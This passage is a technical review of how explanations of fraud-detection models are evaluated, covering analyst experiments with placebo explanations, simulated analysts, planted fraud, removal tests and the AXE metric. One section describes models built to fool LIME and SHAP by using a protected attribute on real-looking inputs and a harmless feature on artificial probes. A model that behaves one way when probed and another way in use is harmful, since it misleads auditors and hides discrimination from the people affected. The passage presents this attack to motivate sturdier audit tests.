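Amarasinghe and colleagues replaced it with percent dollar regret, the share of the possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions. They assumed that an honest customer will later spend three times the value of the present payment, so approving an honest payment of one dollar is worth four dollars. If an analyst declines it, the retailer has a 50 per cent chance of losing the sale and a 10 per cent chance of losing the future spending, for an expected loss of 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 dollars. Approving a fraudulent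 payment costs three times its value, because the retailer loses the goods, pays a surcharge, risks penalties from card processors and may attract more fraud. Declining a fraudulent payment costs nothing. Hence:

Regret = (0.8 × value of declined honest payments + 3 × value of approved frauds) ÷ (4 × value of all honest payments)

Suppose an analyst decides on three payments.

| Payment | Decision | Loss | Possible revenue |
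|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, $100 | Declined | 80 | 400 |
| Fraudulent, $50 | Approved | 150 | 0 |
| Honest, $200 | Approved | 0 | 800 |
| Total | | 230 | 1,200 |

The regret is 230/1,200, or about 19 per cent. Declining every payment always gives a regret of 20 per cent (0.8/4). If 15 per cent of payments are fraudulent, and fraudulent and honest payments have the same average value, approving every payment gives about 13 per cent.

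Some of these costs are guesses. The retailer's data showed that customers came back 2.3 times a year on average, but not how often a declined customer completes the purchase with another card, so the researchers assumed a 50% chance. They based the cost of fraud and the risk of losing a customer on conversations with the analysts. They also recalculated regret with a range of other values for each cost and found no significant difference between conditions for any combination.

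The printed formula for regret has the wrong sign for the cost of fraud. It adds α times the value of approved frauds to the losses, and the researchers set α to −3. The $50 fraud in the example would therefore reduce the losses by $150, making regret (80 − 150)/1,200, or about −6 per cent. The paper also defines regret as one minus realised revenue divided by possible revenue. With α at −3, that definition gives the right answer, because a negative revenue increases the loss. The version that Amarasinghe and colleagues published in 2024 repeats the error.

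The incorrect printed sign does not seem to have affected the results. With the score alone, the analysts declined 12 per cent of honest payments and missed 50.7 per cent of frauds. If all payments had the same value, the regret would be 9.1 per cent with the correct sign and −4.3 per cent with the printed one. The reported figure is 8.9 per cent.

### Real and fake explanations

In a drug trial, some patients get a sham pill because people may feel better simply from being treated. An explanation could have a similar effect, since an analyst who sees any list of reasons may think harder about the payment. Placebo conditions are rare in research on computer interfaces. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) found 27 publications on placebo effects, four of which compared a working system with a sham one. It also describes an experiment in which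 sham buttons for regulating social media content increased people's trust and feeling of control.

Amarasinghe and colleagues used two kinds of placebo explanation. The random explanations listed features picked at random from the full feature set, so they could occasionally include a relevant one. The irrelevant explanations listed facts that an analyst could verify but had no correlation with fraud, such as the seconds in the timestamp, the house number, or whether the amount contained a 4. The software coloured each of these facts red or green at random.

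| What the analysts saw | Regret | Seconds per payment | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Honest payments declined | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
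| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

Regret was lower when analysts saw random features as a placebo than when they saw explanations from any of the three real methods, though none of the differences in regret is statistically significant. If the content of the explanations had helped the analysts, regret should have been lower with the real ones.

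The score raised accuracy by nearly six points (p = 0.03) without a significant change in regret. The analysts declined fewer honest payments but caught no more fraud, and a missed fraud costs as much as 3.75 declined honest payments of the same value. In the first experiment, the score had lowered accuracy by 11 points.

Analysts caught a smaller share of the fraud in all five explanation conditions than with the score alone. With only about 75 frauds per condition, the drops for the real methods were not significant. Analysts shown irrelevant features caught the smallest share, 29.9 per cent. Amarasinghe and colleagues call the placebo results very similar to the others, which is true of regret but not of the share of fraud caught.

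Explanations slowed the analysts down. They took 16 seconds longer per payment with TreeSHAP than with the score alone (p = 0.01) and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03). LIME added 6 seconds, which was not significant. The irrelevant features added 11 seconds (p = 0.08), so much of the delay may have come from reading six more lines, whatever they contained.

These times include a ten-minute penalty for each escalated payment, to account for the senior colleague's work. Escalations contribute about 35 of the 79 seconds with data only and 13 of the 51 seconds with the score. Without the penalty, the averages would be roughly 44 seconds with data only, 38 with the score and 48 with TreeSHAP. The score would then cut the average by 6 seconds instead of 28, but TreeSHAP would still add 10.

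### Surer, but no better

After each decision, the analysts rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They gave the top rating, "I'm sure", to 12 per cent of their decisions with payment data only and 24 per cent with the score. With explanations, this rose to 27 per cent for TreeSHAP, 33 per cent for TreeInterpreter and 36 per cent for LIME. They also rated the available information, giving it one of the top two ratings for 54 per cent of payments with the score alone and 68 per cent with LIME.

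The analysts' decisions did not improve with their confidence. They were most confident when using LIME, but their regret was also highest with it, although the difference in regret could be chance. If they had really been surer, they should also have escalated fewer payments, but they did not.

When the analysts saw placebo explanations, their confidence fell back to about the level they had with the score alone. They also rated the available information lower than when they had seen only the payment data, even though they still had all of that data. So they could tell sensible explanations from placebos, but which kind they saw made no measurable difference to regret. A survey of these analysts would have ranked LIME well above the random features, and a retailer that relied on the survey would have paid for an explanation method that did not measurably improve its revenue.

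Other evaluations in finance rely on such ratings. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals compared ordinary feature lists with explanations that traced a path through related transactions. They preferred the paths on every questionnaire measure. The researchers took this to confirm that the system was ready for effective collaboration between people and AI, but the Feedzai analysts' ratings were also favourable.

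In interviews after the experiment, the three analysts described different habits. One checked the explanations carefully against the data. Another stopped using them when they made no sense, and became faster. The third said the explanations could point to parts of the data worth a closer look, but only if they consistently fitted past experience. The analysts wanted to know how reliable an explanation had been for earlier payments, and one suggested putting the important information in a single window to avoid scrolling.

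### How much three analysts can show

Three people are a small sample, even though they were all the fraud analysts the partner organisation had. There were too few analysts to assign to conditions at random, so the researchers randomly assigned the payments instead. When they corrected the decision times for differences between the analysts, they found nearly the same slowdowns, so it is unlikely that one unusually slow person produced the result. Analysts at another company might still behave differently.

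The analysts always worked with the data first, then the score, then the explanations, starting with TreeSHAP and ending with the placebos. Some of the time saved by the score may therefore be a practice effect, since people usually get faster as they repeat a task. Practice can't explain why the analysts then became slower with explanations. It may explain why they were slower with TreeSHAP than with random features (p = 0.08), because they may have learned to ignore the explanations by the end. Confidence also rose from stage to stage, which could account for part of LIME's lead over the score alone. But confidence fell again with the placebos, so the content of the explanations must have affected how confident the analysts felt.

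The experiment covered only payments that the model scored as neither clearly fraudulent nor clearly legitimate. An explanation for such a score often lists reasons both for and against suspicion, which doesn't help the analyst decide. The results don't show whether explanations would help analysts with clear-cut scores or help engineers find faults in the model.

The researchers assumed that the senior colleague always decides correctly. An analyst who escalated everything would therefore have zero regret, with each payment taking ten minutes. This assumption favours the data-only condition, in which the analysts escalated most often. The setting was also somewhat artificial because the analysts, unlike at work, got no feedback on their mistakes. At least some of them also seem to have checked the listed features more thoroughly than they normally would, which may have inflated the slowdown.

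Most seriously, the estimates of regret are imprecise. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) analysed the same decisions in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* and calculated 90 per cent confidence intervals for regret of 6.8 to 11.2 per cent with the score alone and 7.8 to 11.6 per cent with TreeSHAP. Intervals this wide could hide a benefit of one or two percentage points, which would matter to a retailer with a regret of 9 per cent. The experiment found no evidence that explanations improve decisions, but this does not show that they don't.

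Some conditions may also have had harder payments than others. Martin and colleagues calculated the fraud model's regret without an analyst for the payments in several conditions. The same model had a regret of 10.2 per cent on the TreeInterpreter payments and 16.4 per cent on the LIME payments. The intervals are wide here too, but LIME's result may be poor partly because the payments in its condition happened to be harder.

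The two experiments also contradict each other less than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain in accuracy from explanations in the first experiment was not significant, but Amarasinghe and colleagues describe it as significant. Only the effect of the score on accuracy clearly reversed. The repeat changed the fraud rate, the options and the sample size at the same time, so nobody can tell which change caused the reversal.

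### Why a faithful explanation can be useless

The analysts' results measure how useful the explanations were, so they don't show whether the explanations were faithful. Suppose the model gives a payment a high score because the delivery address is far from the cardholder's home, and TreeSHAP correctly reports this. An experienced analyst already checks the addresses first, so she spends a few seconds reading the explanation and learns nothing new. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that something like this happened, and that the model relied on the same signs of fraud as the analysts.

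A mathematical result suggests we should expect this. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove that an explanation adds nothing to the expected success of an ideal decision-maker, who knows exactly how all the available information relates to the outcome and always makes the best choice. Software computes the explanation from the input and the model's output, so anything the explanation implies about fraud already follows from those two. An ideal analyst who had every feature the model uses would not need the model's output either.

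Explanations can therefore help only people who fall short of this ideal, for instance because they can't weigh more than a hundred columns in a minute. Whether an explanation helps depends on what its reader would otherwise overlook, so the same faithful list might help a trainee but not someone with ten years' experience.

Guo and colleagues separate three quantities that an evaluation could measure:

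- the most that anyone could gain by making perfect use of the available information
- the part of this gain that people do not already achieve by their own judgement
- the actual change in people's decisions when they get the explanation

The fraud experiments measured only the last of these. When it is close to zero, the explanation may be bad, or the analysts may already have used most of the useful information in the payment data. The second is plausible in a review band, which consists of the payments that the model could not classify from the same data.

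The fraud results are not unusual. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people who made decisions with AI help. About half of the studies included explanations, which did not significantly improve the decisions.

### Simulated analysts

An experiment with professionals can cover only a few explanation methods. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, proposed screening the methods first with simulated users. A simulated user is a separate machine-learning model that receives the same information as a participant would and learns to give the right answer. The researchers train one for each explanation method and compare their accuracy on new cases. If a simulated user can't find useful information in an explanation, a person probably can't either.

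Chen and colleagues tried simulated users on three tasks, including detecting faults in training data like those Kaur and colleagues had planted. When one explanation was clearly better than another for the simulated users, it was also clearly better for people. The researchers intended the simulation to prepare for human studies, not replace them, because simulated users lack human biases and don't get tired or distracted.

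Martin and colleagues applied the idea to the payments from the repeat experiment. For each explanation method, they trained a random forest on 1,000 payments to recognise fraud from the payment data, the score and the explanation, and tested it on the 500 payments the analysts had seen. They also trained versions that received only the score and the explanation.

| Explanation | Regret of simulated analyst | Regret of simulated analyst without payment data | Regret of real analysts |
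|---|---|---|---|
| None (score only) | 9.7% | – | 9.2% |
| TreeInterpreter | 7.1% | 7.2% | 10.0% |
| TreeSHAP | 8.1% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| LIME | 10.3% | 15.2% | 11.6% |

(The 9.2 per cent for real analysts differs slightly from the 8.9 per cent in the original analysis, probably because the two teams processed the data differently.)

No explanation made a significant difference to the simulated analysts, and Martin and colleagues count this as support for the simulation, since the real analysts had not benefited either. This support is weak because a test with 500 payments has little power and would often miss a real difference. Guo and colleagues' argument also implies that a simulated analyst that learned perfectly from the payment data could not benefit from any explanation.

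The simulation also poorly predicted the real analysts' decisions about individual payments. Martin and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve, the probability that a payment the analysts declined ranks above one they approved. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The simulated analysts had values between 0.68 and 0.73, and the fraud model's score alone predicted the decisions about equally well.

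The versions without payment data are more informative because they show how much of the evidence of fraud an explanation retains. With TreeInterpreter, analysts decided nearly as well from six features and the score as from the whole payment record of 112 features. With LIME, regret rose significantly, by about five points. A likely reason is that LIME lists the same feature in almost every explanation, which does little to distinguish fraudulent payments from legitimate ones.

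Martin and colleagues suggest that analysts might save time if they saw only the score and the explanation, but nobody has yet tested this with analysts at work. They asked three analysts to rate the importance of each feature for various kinds of fraud, from 0 to 4, and the features in the explanations averaged a little over 2. For honest payments the averages were below 1.3, because the analysts regard all features as about equally important when nothing is wrong. To approve a payment, they want to see that everything is in order, and a list of six features can't show them that.

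### A larger study in 2026

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) studied the question again with 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts. The participants made 3,735 decisions on five datasets, which included loan applications, health records and real card payments. They saw the model's score with or without an explanation. The explanations came from eight variants of the Shapley value, which differ in how they fill in features treated as unknown. All eight used the same display, a bar chart of four features with a short sentence about each. The order of conditions was random, unlike in the earlier experiments.

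No variant significantly improved accuracy, but the estimates are again imprecise. For a typical variant, the 95 per cent interval for the odds of a correct decision runs from about 0.7 to 1.5 times the odds without an explanation. If people are right 80 per cent of the time without an explanation, this range means they would be right between 74 and 86 per cent of the time with one.

Three explanation variants made participants more confident. Conditional Shapley values had the largest effect, raising the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58 per cent. Two other variants had almost no effect on confidence.

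Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. Their evidence is that participants were wrong much more often when the model's score was wrong. This suggests that participants may have followed the score, but it could also mean only that some cases are hard for both people and models. A direct test would compare how often people accept a wrong score with and without an explanation.

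The study also compared participants' opinions with several automatic measures of explanation quality. None of the measures predicted which explanations people would find clear or reassuring. One variant concentrated its attributions on the fewest features and scored best on a test that restores features in order of importance and records how quickly the model's confidence recovers, but participants tended to find it confusing.

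## Substitute tests of accuracy on fraud tables

The fraud analysts' decisions didn't show whether the explanations were right about the model, and most research on explainable fraud detection doesn't test that either. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (Uddin and Aziz, 2026) cites a review in which more than 80 per cent of studies reported the model's predictive performance as a stand-in for the quality of its explanations. But *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) found a weak correlation between predictive performance and explanation quality across 32 general datasets.

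Researchers who do test explanations compare them with the weights of a simpler model, plant frauds whose signs they know, delete the top-ranked features, or check how well those features predict the model's output.

### A simpler model's weights as the answer key

Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, used IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of 590,540 online card payments, 3.5 per cent of them fraudulent. They kept 24 of its 433 features, chosen because they came with some description. They trained six kinds of model on the fraud labels, including random forests and a neural network, and two more without the labels, which flag unusual payments.

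Psychoula and colleagues judged LIME and SHAP by treating the ten most important features in a logistic regression as the ground truth. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Anyone can read the weights, and regulators widely accept the model. In explanations of a single payment, LIME's top ten included seven of the ground-truth features and SHAP's included eight. When SHAP explained the two models trained without labels, only four matched.

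Two lists of ten features picked at random from 24 would share 4.2 on average (10 × 10 ÷ 24), so an overlap of four is no better than chance. An overlap of seven or more would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, so the other explanations do resemble the logistic regression, even though they were meant to describe different models.

Suppose a random forest gives high fraud scores only to payments made from a new phone at night. Logistic regression can't represent this combination unless an engineer adds a column for it, so it may rely mainly on the amount instead. A test that scores explanations of the forest by their agreement with the regression would then rate an explanation that wrongly reports the amount above one that correctly reports the phone and the hour.

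Logistic regression was also the weakest of the eight models. Its area under the curve was 0.533, compared with 0.709 for gradient-boosted trees and 0.5 for guessing. The 0.533 probably understates its performance, because it equals the model's average recall, as happens when software computes the area from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores. Still, the better models had learned something about fraud that logistic regression had missed, and the answer key omits it.

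The weights don't even reliably show which features contributed most to the logistic regression's own predictions. Suppose the model adds 2 to the total for a new phone and 0.1 for each payment in the past day. If a customer with a familiar phone has made 30 payments, the payments contribute 3 and the phone contributes nothing, even though the phone has the larger weight. Weights also depend on units, so recording the amount in cents instead of euros divides its weight by 100.

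Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) raise another objection to such keys in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*. Suppose a model has two features with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The usual measures of agreement compare only ranks and signs, so any explanation that gives both features positive credit and ranks the first above the second gets a perfect score. The same explanation would also get a perfect score if the weights were 0.99 and 0.01, although the second feature would then hardly matter.

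A fairer test would be to explain the logistic regression itself and compare the result with each feature's actual contribution to that prediction. But passing it would be weak evidence that a method works on forests or neural networks, because many methods that disagree on complex models agree on linear ones. Similarly, when Psychoula and colleagues changed SHAP's reference data from honest payments to fraudulent ones, the explanations of logistic regression stayed fairly consistent, while those of the random forest, the boosted trees and the neural network changed more.

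### Planted fraud

Researchers can also create the fraud themselves, so they know what is wrong with each fraudulent record. A group at the University of Würzburg has done this for occupational fraud, in which employees misuse their employer's assets. Companies record purchases, stock and payments in enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems but keep these records secret.

The group therefore used ERPsim, a training game in which participants run a simulated manufacturing company. *Open ERP System Data For Occupational Fraud Detection* (Tritscher and colleagues, 2022) describes how the group developed fraud scenarios with auditing experts. The participants' play produced both normal business and fraud. The University of Würzburg's *ERP fraud data* contains records of five runs of the game. The researchers know about every fraud they planted, whereas Achmea knew of only a fraction of its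 frauds.

*Towards Explainable Occupational Fraud Detection* (2022) trained several detectors on these data and explained them with SHAP. Some detectors did well on both detection and explanation, but good detection did not guarantee good explanations. When a detector found fraud well but its explanations were poor, SHAP may have misidentified what the detector used, or the detector may have caught the frauds using something other than the signs an auditor would point to.

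Suppose a purchasing clerk pays a supplier €90 for material that normally costs €60, and the two share the extra €30. An auditor would point to the price. But if the same player committed every fraud in the game, a detector could catch them all by the clerk's user account and ignore the price. An explanation of that detector that lists the price would match the answer key even though it is wrong about the detector, while one that correctly lists the account would not match.

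Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish ground truth about how the data arose from ground truth about which features influence the model's prediction, even if the model has learned a spurious correlation. Only the second kind can be used to test faithfulness. Planted fraud supplies the first kind. It can stand in for the second if researchers ensure that a detector can succeed only by using the planted sign, as Zhou and colleagues tried to do with their watermarked bird images.

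Detectors that work without labels widen the gap because they flag unusual records rather than fraud. The clerk's purchase might stand out for its quantity when the fraud is in the price. *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection* (Tritscher, Krause and Hotho, 2023) reviews explanation methods for such detectors and demonstrates the methods' limitations in several experiments.

The University of Würzburg group later replaced the players with software agents. *Data Generation for Explainable Occupational Fraud Detection* (2024) describes a simulation that produces company records, labelled frauds and the correct explanation of each fraud. The group uses these to choose and tune explanation methods for a company's unlabelled records, and on two datasets this procedure distinguished better methods from worse ones. However, the simulation creates the correct explanations along with the data,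 independently of any detector. Tuning a method to match them could produce explanations that resemble an auditor's regardless of what the detector actually uses.

One can find out whether the detector used the price by changing it to €60 and rerunning the detector. If the score stays the same, the price alone did not produce it.

### Deleting the top features

Removal tests, which researchers also use on brain images, apply this idea to real data, where nobody has planted anything. The software ranks the features by their attributions, replaces the top *k* with a neutral value and runs the model again. Comprehensiveness is the resulting drop in the model's score. Sufficiency is the score that remains when the software keeps the top *k* features and replaces the others. If the explanation is faithful, both should be high.

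This reasoning fails when features can substitute for each other. Suppose a fraud model returns the larger of two warning signals, f = max(a, b). Signal a is 1 if the card is on a list of stolen cards, and b is 1 if the phone has a history of fraud. For a payment with a = b = 1, the score is 1. Setting either signal to 0 leaves the score at 1, because the other signal is still 1. Setting both to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0.

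The Shapley value gives each signal 0.5. Whichever signal the calculation reveals first raises the score from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit, and each comes first in half of the orders. Suppose the model instead returns the smaller signal, min(a, b), so it raises the alarm only when both are present.

| Model | Drop without a | Drop without b | Drop without both | Score with a only | Shapley values |
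|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| min(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

SHAP gives the same explanation for both models, and it is correct by SHAP's own definition. With *k* = 1, the explanation has a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of 1 for the first model, but a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0 for the second. The scores depend on how the model combines the signals, not on how good the explanation is. Scores like the first model's are probably common on fraud tables, which contain many near-duplicate columns.

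Uddin and Aziz applied both tests to SHAP explanations of models trained on the IEEE-CIS data. The models included XGBoost, an ensemble of trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences. They measured the area under the curve for many payments together, so their comprehensiveness is the drop in this area and their sufficiency is the area that remains.

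| Model and measure | Top 5 features | Top 10 | Top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, comprehensiveness | 0.1933 | 0.2595 | 0.2877 |
| XGBoost, sufficiency | 0.5000 | 0.5011 | 0.5108 |
| LSTM, comprehensiveness | 0.5532 | 0.0672 | 0.1333 |
| LSTM, sufficiency | 0.4949 | −0.0014 | 0.6498 |

Uddin and Aziz conclude that SHAP is reliable for XGBoost and unreliable for the LSTM, partly because the LSTM's sufficiency with five features is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. But XGBoost's sufficiency with five features is exactly 0.5 and hardly rises with fifteen, so by this measure SHAP's explanations of XGBoost are as poor as its explanations of the LSTM.

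Some of the LSTM's results look like errors. An area under the curve can't be negative, so −0.0014 must be a mistake or a different quantity. Removing five features lowers the LSTM's area by 0.55, while removing ten lowers it by only 0.07. The complete LSTM had an area of 0.84 on the test data, so a loss of 0.55 would leave about 0.29, and the model would usually rate honest payments as more suspicious than fraudulent ones.

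XGBoost's comprehensiveness is more believable because it rises steadily as the software removes more features. But a loss of 0.19 is hard to judge without knowing how much the model would lose if the software removed five features at random.

Uddin and Aziz also tested a graph neural network, which links payments that share a card or a merchant. The network compresses the payment and its neighbours into 64 internal numbers, and the explanations rank those numbers instead of the original features. The network's sufficiency was only about 0.06, but Uddin and Aziz rightly warn against comparing this with the other models' scores. An analyst couldn't use such an explanation anyway, because it doesn't include any fact about the payment.

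### Payments that could not exist

XGBoost's sufficiency may be so low because the test keeps only five of each payment's 431 features and replaces the other 426. The resulting rows differ from one another in only five features and resemble no payment in the training data. If the trees send nearly all the rows to the same leaves, the rows get nearly the same score, and the area under the curve is 0.5 even if the explanation found the right five features.

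Removing a single feature can also create an impossible row. Suppose a customer has made twelve payments today, six of them in the past hour. If the software replaces the twelve with the average, which is two, the row then shows six payments in the past hour but only two in the whole day. The training data contains no such customer, so the model's score may change because the row is strange, not because the number of payments today mattered.

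Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid impossible rows by inventing a table in which every combination of values is possible. Each of three features takes values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label is 1 whenever

0.5 × sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 × sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 × sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6.

They trained a neural network on about four million such rows. To find a feature's true importance in one row, they lowered the feature's value by one step and recorded how much the network's output changed. The altered row is always valid, and the result comes from the network itself, not from the formula that produced the labels.

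The answer still depends on the step size. When all three features are 1, the sum is 0.875. Lowering x₁ by one step changes the sum by less than 0.0001, so the output should barely move and x₁ gets almost no importance. Lowering x₁ to 0 would reduce the sum to 0.375 and reverse the prediction. A single-step test suits gradients, which also measure the effect of tiny changes, better than SHAP, which compares the feature's value with a reference that may be far away.

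On real data, a possible remedy is to retrain the model, as Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2018. The researcher deletes the top-ranked features from every row of the training data, trains a new model on what remains and measures how far accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained on rows with blanks, the blanks no longer produce strange scores.

But the test measures the new model instead of the old one that the explanation describes. Suppose the table lists each amount in both euros and dollars, and the old model used only the euros. A correct explanation ranks the euros as most important. After the euros are deleted, the new model learns to use the dollars and loses no accuracy, so the test wrongly makes the euros look unimportant.

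The blanks can also reveal which payments are fraudulent. If an explanation method ranks the shop's country first mainly for fraudulent payments, the deletion leaves most of those payments without a country. The new model can then recognise fraud by the missing country, and its accuracy may stay high or even rise.

### Tests that resemble the methods they judge

Removal tests and explanation methods often do nearly the same thing. Pereira and colleagues tested Feature Ablation, which replaces each feature with its average and uses the change in the model's output as the attribution. They scored it with a measure that also changes features and checks whether the output changes in line with the attributions. On a scale from −1 to 1, Feature Ablation often scored 0.98 or more. They explain these high scores by the logic that the method and the measure share.

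For samples that all the models classified correctly, Feature Ablation's average score was between 0.81 and 0.94, depending on how accurate the models were. Kernel SHAP scored between 0.28 and 0.57. A second removal test, called selectivity, removes features one after another in order of importance, and the methods almost tied on it. In one typical group of models, Feature Ablation scored 0.488, LIME 0.495 and Kernel SHAP 0.500, where lower is better. Someone who used only the first test would conclude that Feature Ablation was far better.

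Rawal and colleagues show that this problem is built into a large class of tests, which make altered copies of an input and measure how well an explanation accounts for the model's outputs on those copies. Han and colleagues showed that many explanation methods fit a linear model to their own set of altered copies. Such a method gets the best possible score when the test uses the same copies and measures errors in the same way, so the choice of test determines which method wins. For example, a test that adds random noise and squares the errors favours LIME.

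Even a clear result from a removal test can be hard to interpret. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of models that predict malnutrition in Madagascar, using 83 features and only 253 records. For XGBoost explained by SHAP, fidelity was 0.620 whether the top three features or 82 features were replaced with averages. With LIME, it fell from 0.622 to 0.620.

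They attribute the flat scores to overconfidence, arguing that the model's predictions were so close to 0 or 1 that they changed by about the same fraction whichever features were removed. Another reading also fits the numbers. If XGBoost relied on only two or three features and both methods found them, removing 79 more would make no difference, and the flat scores would be a sign of excellent explanations. Removing three random features would help show which reading is right. A similar score would support overconfidence, and a score near 1 would support the other reading.

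The score would be near 1 because the printed formula runs opposite to the researchers' description. It is

Fidelity = 1 − |original output − output after removal| ÷ |original output|,

so it equals 1 when removal changes nothing. Ralinirina and colleagues nevertheless read a value near 1 as proof that the removed features mattered. For their neural network, LIME's top three features had a fidelity of 0.984, and they call these features genuinely important. By the formula, removing them changed the output by just 1.6 per cent. Removing SHAP's top three changed it by about 16 per cent, but SHAP got the lower fidelity score.

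### Predicting the model's output from real payments

Rawal and colleagues designed a test, AXE, that needs neither an answer key nor altered inputs. They start from three principles: the best explanation should be able to differ between inputs, it should be able to differ between models, and the score should not depend on how the model treats inputs unlike the real data, a requirement they call on-manifold evaluation. In their view, answer keys based on a model's weights violate the first two principles, and removal tests violate the third.

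AXE is based on the idea that important features should help predict the model's output. For each payment, it takes the *n* features with the largest attributions and finds the *k* payments in the dataset that are closest on those features. If the model flagged most of them, AXE predicts that the model flagged this payment too. Otherwise, it predicts that the model did not. The score is the share of payments for which this prediction is correct.

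Suppose a model flags every payment above €500, including one of €900 made at 3 a.m. One explanation of that decision lists the amount. The five payments closest in amount range from €850 to €950, and the model flagged them all, so their majority vote matches the model's decision on the €900 payment. Another explanation lists the hour. The five payments closest to 3 a.m. include three small ones that the model approved, so their majority vote doesn't match.

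Rawal and colleagues illustrate AXE's advantage over removal tests with 20,000 artificial points in four clusters. The model returns 1 when the first feature is positive and ignores the second. For a point at (2, 2), AXE gives about 1.0 to an explanation that names the first feature and about 0.5 to one that names the second. They compare AXE with PGI, a standard test that adds random noise to the top features and measures how much the output changes. PGI gives both explanations zero unless the noise is large enough to move the point across the boundary at 0, and noise that large often produces points unlike the data.

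AXE, with four features and five neighbours, was also used to score explanations of one diabetes prediction by a neural network. SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and plain gradients 0.4.

### Explanations designed to mislead

The main experiment used models built to mislead explanation methods. An earlier attack had shown how a lender could hide discrimination from LIME and SHAP, which probe a model mostly with artificial inputs. The lender's model uses a protected attribute, such as sex, for inputs that look like real applicants, and a harmless feature for inputs that look artificial. LIME or SHAP then reports the harmless feature, although it has no effect on decisions about real applicants.

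Rawal and colleagues built ten such models from three datasets on credit and crime. For each model, they compared an explanation that names the protected attribute with explanations that name the harmless features. A test passes if it gives the true explanation a higher score than every false one.

| Test | What it measures | Failures in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGI | Change in output after adding noise to the top features | 3 |
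| PGU | Change in output after adding noise to the least important features (lower is better) | 7 |
| AXE | Accuracy of the neighbours' vote | 0 |

On one of the credit models, the false explanation scored 0.148 on PGI and the true one only 0.032, because the noise created the artificial inputs on which the harmless feature determined the model's output. On AXE, the false explanation scored 0.68 and the true one 1.00.

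The result is strong evidence against using noise to audit someone who may be hiding something. But it was an easy test of AXE because the models used a single feature. Applicants who shared the protected attribute therefore nearly always got the same decision. Real fraud models use dozens of features, often in combination.

The other explanations named neither the protected attribute nor a harmless decoy. Their scores, between 0.53 and 0.79, are more worrying because the model ignored the features they named. Guessing the more common decision accounts for part of these scores. In one of the two crime datasets, the unused features outscored the decoys, perhaps because some of them correlate with race.

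AXE tests whether a feature predicts the model's output, not whether the model uses that feature. If a fraud model uses the billing country, and the delivery country matches it for 99 per cent of payments, an explanation that wrongly names the delivery country will score almost as well as the correct one.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, apply the same three principles to a set of models that perform about equally well, which statisticians call a Rashomon set. They argue that a bank choosing between two such models needs explanations that show how the models work differently. A shared answer key would hide those differences because it would give the same explanation a high score for both models. The argument is new, but the results come from the 2025 experiment.

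AXE can't fully solve this problem either, because its only information about the model is its outputs on real data. Suppose one fraud model uses the billing country and another uses the delivery country, and the two countries match in every recorded payment. Both models give the same outputs, so AXE must give any explanation the same score for both, even though an explanation that names the billing country is correct for only one of them. Only a payment where the countries differ could distinguish the models, and on-manifold evaluation rules out inventing one. This restriction protects AXE from models that behave deceptively on artificial inputs, but it also prevents AXE from detecting real differences between models whose outputs match on the existing data.

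Fraud data would cause AXE some further difficulties:

- If a model flags 3.5 per cent of payments, a vote that always predicts "not flagged" is right 96.5 per cent of the time, so a poor explanation can score well. The software can replace accuracy with a measure better suited to rare events, which the procedure allows.
- AXE ignores whether an attribution is positive or negative. It gives the same score to an explanation in which a new phone raised the suspicion and to one in which the phone lowered it.
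- Some features predict nothing alone. If a model flags payments whose billing and delivery countries differ, neither country predicts much by itself, and AXE needs to look at both together.

AXE depends on the number of features, *n*, so Rawal and colleagues suggest calculating it for every possible *n* and combining the results.

They also compared AXE with eight older measures on four datasets, and included randomly generated explanations as a check. PGI and PGU ranked the random explanations particularly high. The other six measures, which need a known correct explanation to compare against, disagreed widely with one another.

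### Explanations that never change

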